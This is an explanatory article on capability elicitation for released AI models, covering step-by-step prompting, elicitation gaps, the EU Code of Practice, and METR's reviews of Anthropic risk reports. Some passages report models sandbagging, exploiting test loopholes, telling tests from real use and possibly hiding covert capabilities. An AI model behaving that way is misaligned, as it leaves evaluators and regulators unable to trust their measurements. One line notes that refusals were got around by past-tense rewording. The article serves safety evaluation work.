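# Capability elicitation in monitoring: finding what a released AI model can do through prompting and user feedback

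## What elicitation is and why one test score is not enough

Capability elicitation means finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get its best performance. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Developers and outside testers usually measure one by asking it a fixed set of questions in a fixed way, and the score holds only for that way of asking. The same model may do much better with a different instruction, a calculator, more time or some further training, and anyone with access can try these after release. Elicitation matters most in safety testing, where a developer or a government wants to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm, because a score that is too low can make a dangerous model seem safe.

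### The case of step-by-step prompting

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and the company's own tests found it weak at simple arithmetic such as multiplication. By July, some users had found that the model could solve problems it had been getting wrong if they staged a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* credits early customers of OpenAI's programming interface and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

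Gwern helped publicise the trick and so is not a neutral source, but documents from the time support the account. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (Robertson, 2020) describes getting GPT-3, through AI Dungeon, to add up the numbers in a list. One copy of the model returned the first number and another kept the running total, though the model still had trouble with large additions. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) cites that post and a Twitter user's experiments in the same game. None of these early accounts gives a success rate over a large set of problems. A human also steered the conversation throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the arithmetic the model did on its own.

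Reynolds and McDonell thought that a fixed sentence could replace the human. They suggested "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but didn't measure its effect. Two papers measured the effect of prompting for written-out reasoning in 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) put solved examples with written-out reasoning in front of each question. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". The model wrote out its reasoning, and a second prompt fed that reasoning back and asked for the final answer. Accuracy roughly quadrupled on MultiArith and GSM8K, two sets of mathematical word problems. All the scores below come from one model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002.

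| What the model received | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with written reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The content of the added sentence mattered. Accuracy on MultiArith was 72.2% with the wording that Reynolds and McDonell had proposed, 57.5% with a bare "Let's think", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", which was slightly worse than adding nothing. The added sentence brought no real gain on commonsense questions, and it did not help small models. Accuracy barely rose with model size on the plain question but rose steeply with step-by-step reasoning, so a tester who compared models of different sizes on the plain question would have missed most of the difference between them.

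Even without a step-by-step instruction, the model's score could change with the wording. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, it scored 12.8% or 53.8%, depending only on the phrase that asked for the final answer. Guessing should give about 50%, so the lower score probably reflects answers in the wrong format more than an inability to follow the coin.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and does a limited amount of computation for each, so writing out the steps gives it more computation to reach an answer. Reynolds and McDonell point out that a format that requires the verdict in the first token allows only a single pass of computation, whereas written steps serve as scratch paper. Gwern adds a toy calculation in which a model that gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p* gets the whole problem right with probability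 *pⁿ*. Smaller steps are easier to get right, and with five steps, raising the reliability of each from 90% to 99% raises overall reliability from about 59% to about 95%.

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Matuschak notes that the paper by Wei and colleagues appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and he takes this as a sign that reliable evaluation before public release may not be possible. That is a fair reading, but users had the technique within about two months, so much of the delay was the time formal research took to catch up with them. Also, text-davinci-002 was a later version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so its scores don't show exactly how much the 2020 model could do, although Kojima and colleagues saw a large improvement in the original GPT-3 as well.

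Developers have since built the method into training. Gwern describes training on written-out reasoning as standard by 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the resulting models specially trained cousins of the earlier language models. They are now common, and one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Models now do by default what took a clever prompt in 2020, so a tester who relies on that prompt today should expect it to help much less.

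### The basic terms

A model's *capability* is what it can do under some conditions, while its *propensity* is what it tends to do. GPT-3 could often work through a sum in steps, but it tended to answer at once, and the early tests measured that propensity. A capability is *latent* if the model has it but does not show it under default prompts and settings.

A *standard test* is a fixed set of tasks that testers run with one prompt format, one set of tools and one scoring rule. *Elicitation* is any effort after the main training to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of many answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Another technique is to build a *scaffold*, the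 software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent, carrying out a task over many actions. Elicitation can also include *fine-tuning*, which is additional training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would reach with more effort. Write *S(c)* for the score under conditions *c*, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, time and training, and *c₀* for the conditions of the standard test. Then

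gap = max *S(c)* − *S(c₀)*,

where the maximum runs over all the conditions that a given amount of effort could reach. Testers never observe that maximum. They observe the best score so far, which is a lower bound on it. With Google's PaLM model, for example, Kojima and colleagues got 12.5% on GSM8K from the plain question and 43.0% from the step-by-step sentence. When they had the model solve each problem several times and took the most common answer, the score was 70.1%. The gap was therefore at least 57.6 percentage points, and nothing in those figures tells us where it ended. The AI Security Institute cites research that puts the benefit of elicitation techniques on a par with 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

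*Post-release monitoring* is the gathering of evidence about a model's capabilities, behaviour and effects once people are using it.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

On 17 July 2020, Gwern (2020) reminded users of GPT-3 that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means having the model produce text. A single success shows that a model can do a task, because only one combination of prompt, tools and settings has to work. A failed attempt does not show that the model cannot do it, because another combination might work, including one that nobody has thought of yet. Gwern compares this to giving a child an intelligence test. It is hard to do brilliantly by accident, but a child who is frightened, bored or unwilling can easily do badly.

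The history of step-by-step prompting includes failures of this sort. In one of the examples that Reynolds and McDonell printed to illustrate their sentence, the model gave f(f(3)) as 27 instead of 81 for the function f(x) = x × x. A reader who stopped there would have dismissed a sentence that later raised the MultiArith score of a version of the same model from 17.7% to 72.2%. Under Robertson's post, one reader reported pasting in the opening question and getting back little more than the name of a function. Robertson replied that the reader had perhaps given up too quickly, and admitted almost quitting several times.

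A success does not always show that a model has a capability. The model may have guessed a multiple-choice answer, repeated one from its training data, or received so much help that the user in effect did the task. But if skilled people with good tools and plenty of time try many different approaches and all of them fail, the model is less likely to have the capability, at least for users with no more skill or money than they had.

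Taken without limits, the principle makes inability impossible to establish, since someone can always propose one more prompt. Testers can still defend a narrower claim, for example that a named group with a stated budget and tools did not get the model to do the task, and that a user with similar means would probably fail too. This claim is weaker than "the model cannot do it", but a reader can check it, and it includes the amount of effort behind the result.

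### Where the gap comes from

Sometimes the wording does not suit the task. When Reynolds and McDonell reran the GPT-3 paper's French-to-English test on a mid-sized version of the model, the original prompt without examples scored 18.7 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A prompt with only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3. With the original prompt the model had often not attempted a translation at all, and had carried on with another sentence in French. (Some models also succeed under one phrasing of a question and fail under another with the same meaning, which is a matter of *accessibility*.)

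A low score can also come from a lack of tools or time. A model that must answer at once and can't run code or look anything up may fail a task that it would complete inside a scaffold with an hour of computing.

Training can also hide or suppress a capability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Researchers have got around this training by rewording requests in the past tense. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

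A released model can therefore do new things even though its parameters have not changed. Users find better prompts, programmers write better scaffolds and connect new tools, and computing gets cheaper, so that a hundred attempts at a problem cost what ten did before. If the developer has published the parameters, outsiders can also fine-tune their own versions. In the formula above, *S(c₀)* stays the same while the range of conditions within reach keeps growing. So a test from the week of release goes out of date even if the developer never changes the model. Developers often do change their models, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce OpenAI's published translation scores and thought that unannounced changes to the service might be one reason.

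### Testing before release in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts and on evidence from before December 2025, concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. The report also notes that results depend heavily on the particular prompt and examples, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task. Similarly, if red-teaming, in which people deliberately search a system for weaknesses, finds nothing, that does not show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or access.

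In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did this even though they had not established that the models would give such help.

Much of what Bengio and colleagues say about testing concerns the opposite error. They use "evaluation gap" to mean that test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and most of their examples are of tests that overstate a model's ability. Some models have seen the test questions in training. Others do well on tidy tasks but poorly in ordinary work, as when an agent writes code that runs but that a person must spend considerable time repairing before a real project can use it. The evaluation gap differs from the elicitation gap, and one score can suffer from both. It may overstate how useful a model is to an office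 worker who types a plain request, and understate what a determined specialist could get out of the same model with good tools and a month of work.

Evidence from real use could correct both errors, but there is little of it. Bengio and colleagues find that there is so little incident reporting and monitoring that it is hard to judge how well current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies follow them.

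## Deciding how much effort a test must make

Because evidence from real use is so scarce, most judgements about dangerous capabilities still rest on tests. A tester can always try one more prompt, so someone has to decide when to stop. The most useful way to decide is to ask whose effort the test must match.

### Four possible targets

What testers need depends on whose use of the model they are trying to predict. A shop that wants a chatbot for its customers needs to know what an ordinary user gets from a plain request. A software firm needs to know what a skilled developer could build on the model in a few weeks, and a government worried about attacks on its power grid needs to know what a well-funded group could achieve after months of work. The most demanding target is everyone who will ever use the model, because some of them will have techniques that nobody has invented yet. The values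 below are rough.

| Whose effort | Staff time | Computing budget | Tools | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Minutes or hours per task | A few attempts | Those in the product | The public version |
| Skilled developer | Weeks | Repeated attempts on a small firm's budget | A purpose-built scaffold | The programming interface, and fine-tuning if customers can buy it |
| Well-funded attacker | Months, with subject specialists | Many long attempts in parallel | Anything the group could buy or build | A version with few safeguards, and the parameters if outsiders could get them |
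| Anyone over the model's lifetime | More than any test can supply | Grows as computing gets cheaper | Includes tools that do not exist yet | Every kind of access that users may later gain |

Testers who want to match what an attacker could do need a version of the model with few safeguards, because attackers often find ways around refusals. Some developers have a "helpful-only" version that follows instructions without refusing, which testers can use for this purpose.

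Persistent attackers are not always skilled, and many scenarios for biological weapons concern a novice with plenty of time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of common practice, describes a "threat simulation" in which novices attempt simulated versions of an attack's core steps, with and without the model. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Such a test would overstate the danger if experts wrote the novices' prompts, and would understate it if it left out a prompt or scaffold that a novice could download.

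The elicitation gap depends on how much effort testers and attackers each make. Let *B(e)* be the best score that someone could reach with effort *e*. More effort only adds conditions to try, so *B(e)* never falls as *e* rises. Testers with effort *t* can find at most *B(t)*, and an attacker with effort *a* greater than *t* may reach a higher score, *B(a)*. Testers can account for the difference by raising *t* to the attacker's level or by adding a safety margin to their result, and the European Union's rules call for both.

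### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. Its chairs drafted that part assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation to reduce the risk that testers fail to bring out what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. The methods it lists include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds, tools and more computing time. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario, and must match the expected context of use, with equivalent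 scaffolds and tools. If the developer knows that customers already connect similar models to some kind of software, and cannot rule out the same use of its own model, the tests should reflect that use.

Appendix 3.2 sets a demanding standard, but the effort it requires depends on the misuse scenarios that the developer writes. A developer whose scenarios involve a lone amateur has to make much less effort than one whose scenarios involve a government-backed team. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, conclude that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. So two developers could follow Appendix 3.2 in good faith and test with very different amounts of effort.

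Under Appendix 3.4, testing teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. A doctorate, three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used test would each count as evidence of this. Teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and internal signals. They need enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and engineers to look for software faults and refusals that artificially lower scores. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods.

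Outside evaluators are supposed to get adequate time and resources on the same terms, but in practice they may get much less. For its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, had access to the model and its visible reasoning for 10 business days. METR described the work as preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, so its own tests were a small part of the evidence. The short access period doesn't show a breach of the Code, since the work was preliminary and Anthropic's own staff may have tested for much longer.

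The full requirements do not apply to every test. Developers may run lighter tests, such as automated ones, between full assessments. They must complete a full assessment before release and repeat it when they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. These reasons include further training, new tools, more computing time per answer and better test methods. For their most capable models, they must also update their report to the regulator at least every six months. Exceptions include models whose capabilities have not changed. Unchanged parameters are not enough to qualify, since the Code lists new tools and more computing time as reasons to reassess.

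Measure 4.1 adds the safety margin. A developer must allow for under-elicitation, for improvements after the test, for safeguards that fail and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code gives no formula, but a simple version would be

*M* + *m* < *T*,

where *M* is the best measured score, *m* is the margin and *T* is the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable without more safeguards. Suppose that *T* is 60% and *M* is 45%. With a margin of 10 points the model passes, and with a margin of 20 points it fails, so the decision depends entirely on *m*. The margin has to cover the difference between the testers and today's attackers, and also whatever attackers may learn before the next test. Developers who retest often can therefore justify a smaller one.

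A developer could estimate *m* from experience, by comparing a model's scores at release with the best scores that anyone later got from it. The gap that Kojima and colleagues found for PaLM on word problems was larger than any margin that most developers would think of adding. A gap that size is probably rare now, but it shows how wide a range of margins could count as "appropriate", which is the Code's only guidance on the margin's size.

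### The Code's legal force in late 2026

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that following the Code is adequate for this purpose. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

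The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, with additional questions for the makers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

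It is much less clear whether anyone can check how hard a developer tried. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Until it does, it will largely have to trust a developer's statement that it matched an attacker's effort.

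### What the companies have promised

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework, each company names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, then tests for them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks tie a set of safeguards to each capability, while others call for a second assessment once safeguards are in place. The Forum also advises using the same elicitation techniques across the models in a comparison, varying the prompts, and checking whether a low score reflects a refusal or sandbagging. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much effort to put into elicitation.

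The Code is the three companies' strongest shared commitment on effort, margins and retesting. By signing it, they all accepted duties to match likely attackers, to add a margin for under-elicitation and to reassess when tools or methods improve. Each company still decides what those duties mean in staff, money and points on a test.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

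Two parts of the assessment are most relevant to elicitation. The median score was 21% on risk treatment, which includes monitoring models and comparing results with preset thresholds. It was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting those thresholds, and even the combined best practice reached only 39% there. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and a company that has not defined *T* cannot say how large its margin is. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified, so they have promised little effort on capabilities outside a fixed list.

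Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often kept discretion over important decisions by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. California law may encourage this vagueness, because the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and a vague commitment is harder to violate. The scores measure whether a written commitment exists, but a company may test more thoroughly than it has promised to. Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, has since updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such a change can move a model closer to or further from a threshold without any new test.

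### Upper bound or typical performance

Testers disagree about what to measure. Some want an upper bound, the most that anyone could get from the model, because they think risk depends on the most capable malicious user. If one group can use a model to design a weapon, the model is dangerous even if a million other people could not do the same.

Others prefer to measure typical performance under fixed conditions. With unlimited effort, almost any result can look alarming, because a patient expert may end up doing the task for the model. Results are also hard to compare if testers spend two weeks on one model and two months on another, because the difference in scores may reflect the testers' effort more than the models' abilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes an easier method that avoids this problem, in which testers run the same tests in the same way on a new model and on an older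 one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, it is probably no more dangerous.

A weakness of this method is that the same treatment can reveal a larger share of one model's abilities than of another's. The step-by-step sentence from 2022, for example, helped large models far more than small ones. The older model may also have become more dangerous since its assessment, because users have found better ways to work with it.

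For decisions about severe harm, the argument for measuring an upper bound is stronger than the argument for measuring typical performance. Testers don't need to make unlimited effort, which would be unreasonable to require. They can specify an attacker and a budget, then test both the old and new models with that budget and current techniques. They can also report scores at several increasing budgets. Typical performance is a useful baseline, and it is the better measure for someone choosing a model for ordinary work.

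Testers may be unable to establish even a rough upper bound on a model's capability. They usually try to find one by identifying tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity but that the model still cannot do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish a bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the tests, past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and wrote that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information.

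### What depends on the choice

Anthropic's risk assessment of August 2026 shows how much can depend on a judgement of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating from very low to low for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. The report's list of limitations includes the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes.

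METR published its view in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

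If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its goals and how well it is monitored matter much less. But if the tests understated its abilities, the conclusion has to rest on the safeguards and training that the reviewers found less convincing. The relevant "user" here is the model itself, working with the tools and computing power inside Anthropic, and perhaps with a reason to hide what it can do. A test that matches an ordinary customer's use would provide very little evidence of what the model could do in that setting.

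Jurkovic and colleagues did no new testing for their review, which they described as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day.

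METR has used the same kind of reasoning before, citing limited capabilities as part of its case in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in another Anthropic report inadequate but accepted the report's low-risk conclusion, partly because no public reports of the capability had appeared since. A lack of reports is evidence only to the extent that users had tried to elicit the capability. The argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker with each new model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

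### An effort statement

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can clearly verify or refute. For capability tests, a short statement of how much effort testers made would help. The Code already requires developers to tell the regulator how they elicited the model and what access and resources their testers had, and a public version could fit in one paragraph. The model and all figures in this specimen are invented.

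> We tested whether four people with professional experience in network security, six weeks and $200,000 of computing could get Model X (version 1.2) to carry out the attack in our scenario 4. Four testers with that experience worked for 30 business days, about 900 hours in all, and spent the full computing budget. They used the version with the fewest safeguards and could read its reasoning, but they could not fine-tune it. They tried 40 prompts and three scaffolds, all with a command line and internet access, and ran the best combination 50 times on each of 20 tasks. The model completed 6 tasks (30%) at least once, compared with 2 (10%) in our standard test. One of the 6 came in the last ten days, so more effort might have raised the score further. We read 100 failed runs and found no refusals but two software faults, which we fixed before repeating the affected runs. Adding a margin of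 20 points for fine-tuning and for better techniques over the next six months gives 50%, which is below our 60% threshold for extra safeguards. We conclude that a group with these means would probably fail. We will test again within six months, or sooner if customers gain access to fine-tuning, if we add new tools, or if anyone shows us the model completing a task we recorded as a failure.

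## Varying the prompt and repeating the attempt

Changing the prompt and running a task again are the easiest ways to get better results from a model. They require no new software or access to the parameters, so most users try them first. A tester can try hundreds of prompts in a day, and the highest of several hundred scores will be partly due to luck. Prompting experiments therefore need to be designed so that testers can distinguish real improvements from luck.

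Three public documents describe such a design. The UK AI Security Institute wrote a protocol for its own researchers, partly because elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to transfer from one model or task to another. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* as guidance for outside evaluators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released a draft on the same subject, AI 800-2, that January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March, and NIST had listed no final version by early December. The three documents overlap a good deal because the July guidance builds on the other two. All three are voluntary.

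### Running a prompting experiment

Testers start by measuring a *baseline*, the score the model gets with the standard prompt and settings. They compare the score from every new prompt with this baseline, using the same tasks. The AI Security Institute also asks its researchers to choose the type of analysis in advance and to run a pilot, a small trial to check that the tasks load properly, the model follows the instructions and the scoring works.

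The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that share no tasks. Testers use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks to experiment by hand and read what the model writes. They use a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, to improve the prompt and settings. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which testers don't look at until they finish tuning and then use to produce the reported score. The Network calls failure to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

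Testers should also record what they changed, why, and what happened. Suppose they split 200 tasks into 5 for exploration, 145 for tuning and 50 for evaluation. Their record might look like this (all the figures are invented).

| Version | Change and reason | Tuning tasks solved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard prompt | 58 of 145 (40%) | Baseline |
| 1 | Specified the answer format, because the scorer had rejected correct answers | 70 of 145 (48%) | Keep |
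| 2 | Added five solved examples to version 1, because the model misread some tasks | 67 of 145 (46%) | Reject |
| 3 | Added a request to version 1 to check the answer before giving it | 74 of 145 (51%) | Keep |

On the 50 evaluation tasks, the baseline solves 20 and version 3 solves 24. The gain has shrunk from 11 percentage points to 8, and even the smaller gain may be due to chance. If version 3 solved six tasks that the baseline failed, and failed two that the baseline solved, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

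The record should include Version 2 even though it failed. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results so that colleagues do not repeat the work. Outside readers also need these results to know how many prompts were tried, because the best result from four prompts is more trustworthy than the best from four hundred.

Testers who compare models must decide whether to give them all the same prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) notes that HELM, an established testing framework, typically runs each test with a single fixed prompt. HELM's creators chose simple, generic wording to encourage models that need no "model-specific incantations". That aim is reasonable for a product, but a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what that model can do. The International Network keeps the scoring identical for every model but lets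 the prompts differ when the goal is to find out what each model can do.

A prompt tuned for one deployment may also fail to help in another. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test system that tunes a prompt for each task type and stores the gain over the baseline with the result. When its developers rewrote one description and tried it in three deployments, the change helped in some and hurt in others. They concluded that the gain depends on both the prompt and the deployment, so the record has to name both. For someone monitoring a released model, last year's best prompt is therefore only a starting point after an update.

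### How tuning on the test inflates a score

Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, and with each one the model has a 50% chance of solving any given task. On a test of 50 tasks, each score will vary around 50% with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points. If the 20 scores vary independently, the highest will be about 63% on average. The highest-scoring prompt would score about 50% on new tasks, so the 13 extra points come entirely from choosing the maximum. In practice, the prompts' scores on the same tasks tend to rise and fall together, which makes the inflation smaller. It also shrinks with more tasks, and on a test of 500 the highest score would be about 54%.

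Apart from luck, a score can rise because the prompt supplies the answers. This may happen when a tester reads the failures and adds advice to the prompt. A hint that helps with only one puzzle, or a solved example that closely resembles a test question, raises the score without showing that the model could do similar tasks alone. Automated prompt search can add this kind of help faster and without anyone noticing.

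A tuning set that is too small can also make the final score too low. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examines systems in which several copies of a model discuss whether the evidence supports a claim. Two sets of prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the tuning examples, but their scores on 120 new examples differed by more than 8 percentage points. With only 24 examples, each score has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, so the tie was not surprising. A tester who chose between the two sets at random could easily have picked the worse one and reported its score as the best the system could do.

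The International Network's proportions can therefore work poorly on small tests. If 25 of 100 tasks are used for evaluation, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which is far too wide to show that a model is below a danger threshold. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set matters more. Running each task many times will not fix this, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having so few tasks. One remedy is to split the tasks into four parts, tune on three, score on the fourth, and repeat until each part has served once as the evaluation set. This uses every task for scoring, but it takes about four times as much tuning and measures the tuning method rather than any single prompt.

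A success on a task used to tune the prompt is still evidence that the model can do that task, unless the prompt gave away the solution. But the tester can't treat the success rate on the tuning tasks as the rate to expect on similar tasks.

### Accessibility

Tuning looks for one prompt that works well across many tasks. Testers can also ask how much each result depends on the way someone happens to phrase the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, keep the instructions, tools and scoring the same and change only the wording of the question. They define the *accessibility* of a question *q* as

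*A_q* = the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording of *q*,

where all the wordings have the same meaning. If the model succeeds on *c* of the *m* wordings that a tester tries, the estimate is *c*/*m*. A question is *reliable* if the model succeeds on every wording tested, *absent* if it fails on all of them, and *brittle* if it does anything in between.

Two further measures describe what happens over *k* attempts, each with a different randomly chosen wording:

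Access@k = the average over all questions of 1 − (1 − *A_q*)ᵏ

Reliable@k = the average over all questions of (*A_q*)ᵏ

Access@k is the probability that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the probability that they all do. With a single attempt, both equal the mean accessibility. As *k* grows, Access@k approaches the share of questions that the model can answer with at least one wording, while Reliable@k approaches the share that it answers with every wording.

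Take a test of three questions with accessibilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.

| | Accessibility | Chance of at least one success in five | Chance of five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92 | 0.4⁵ = 0.01 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.64 (Access@5) | 0.34 (Reliable@5) |

On an ordinary test with one wording per question, this model would score one or two out of three, depending on how the test's author worded the second question. Someone who can rephrase that question and try again will almost always get a correct answer, after two and a half attempts on average. But if the model has to be right every time, it can be relied on only for the first question.

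Real tests have few wordings per question, so putting *c*/*m* into the formulas would bias the results. Faghih and colleagues count combinations instead. If C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* wordings out of *m*, the chance that all *k* succeed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*).

### How much depends on wording

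Faghih and colleagues applied these measures to six tests and more than twenty models. A language model wrote the alternative wordings. Two other models judged whether each wording kept the original meaning, and a further automatic check tested whether the two versions implied each other. People examined 1,072 pairs from three of the tests and agreed with the automatic verdict on 97–98% of them. Each question had at least five wordings, with a median of seven to ten depending on the test.

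Each figure below is the median percentage of questions across models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BFCL tests whether it can turn requests into correct calls to software tools. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems, and SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts.

| Test | Correct on the original wording | Correct on every wording | Correct on at least one | Outcome depends on wording |
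|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Rewording GSM8K math word problems let the median model solve 64% of those it had originally failed, without a hint or a new method. The model also failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had originally solved.

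Some of this variation has causes other than wording. Even with settings meant to remove chance, a model's output can vary between runs because of how computers process many requests together. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on the same GSM8K wordings, the estimated accessibility changed for between 5.5% and 11.6% of the questions, a sizeable fraction of the 20% in the table.

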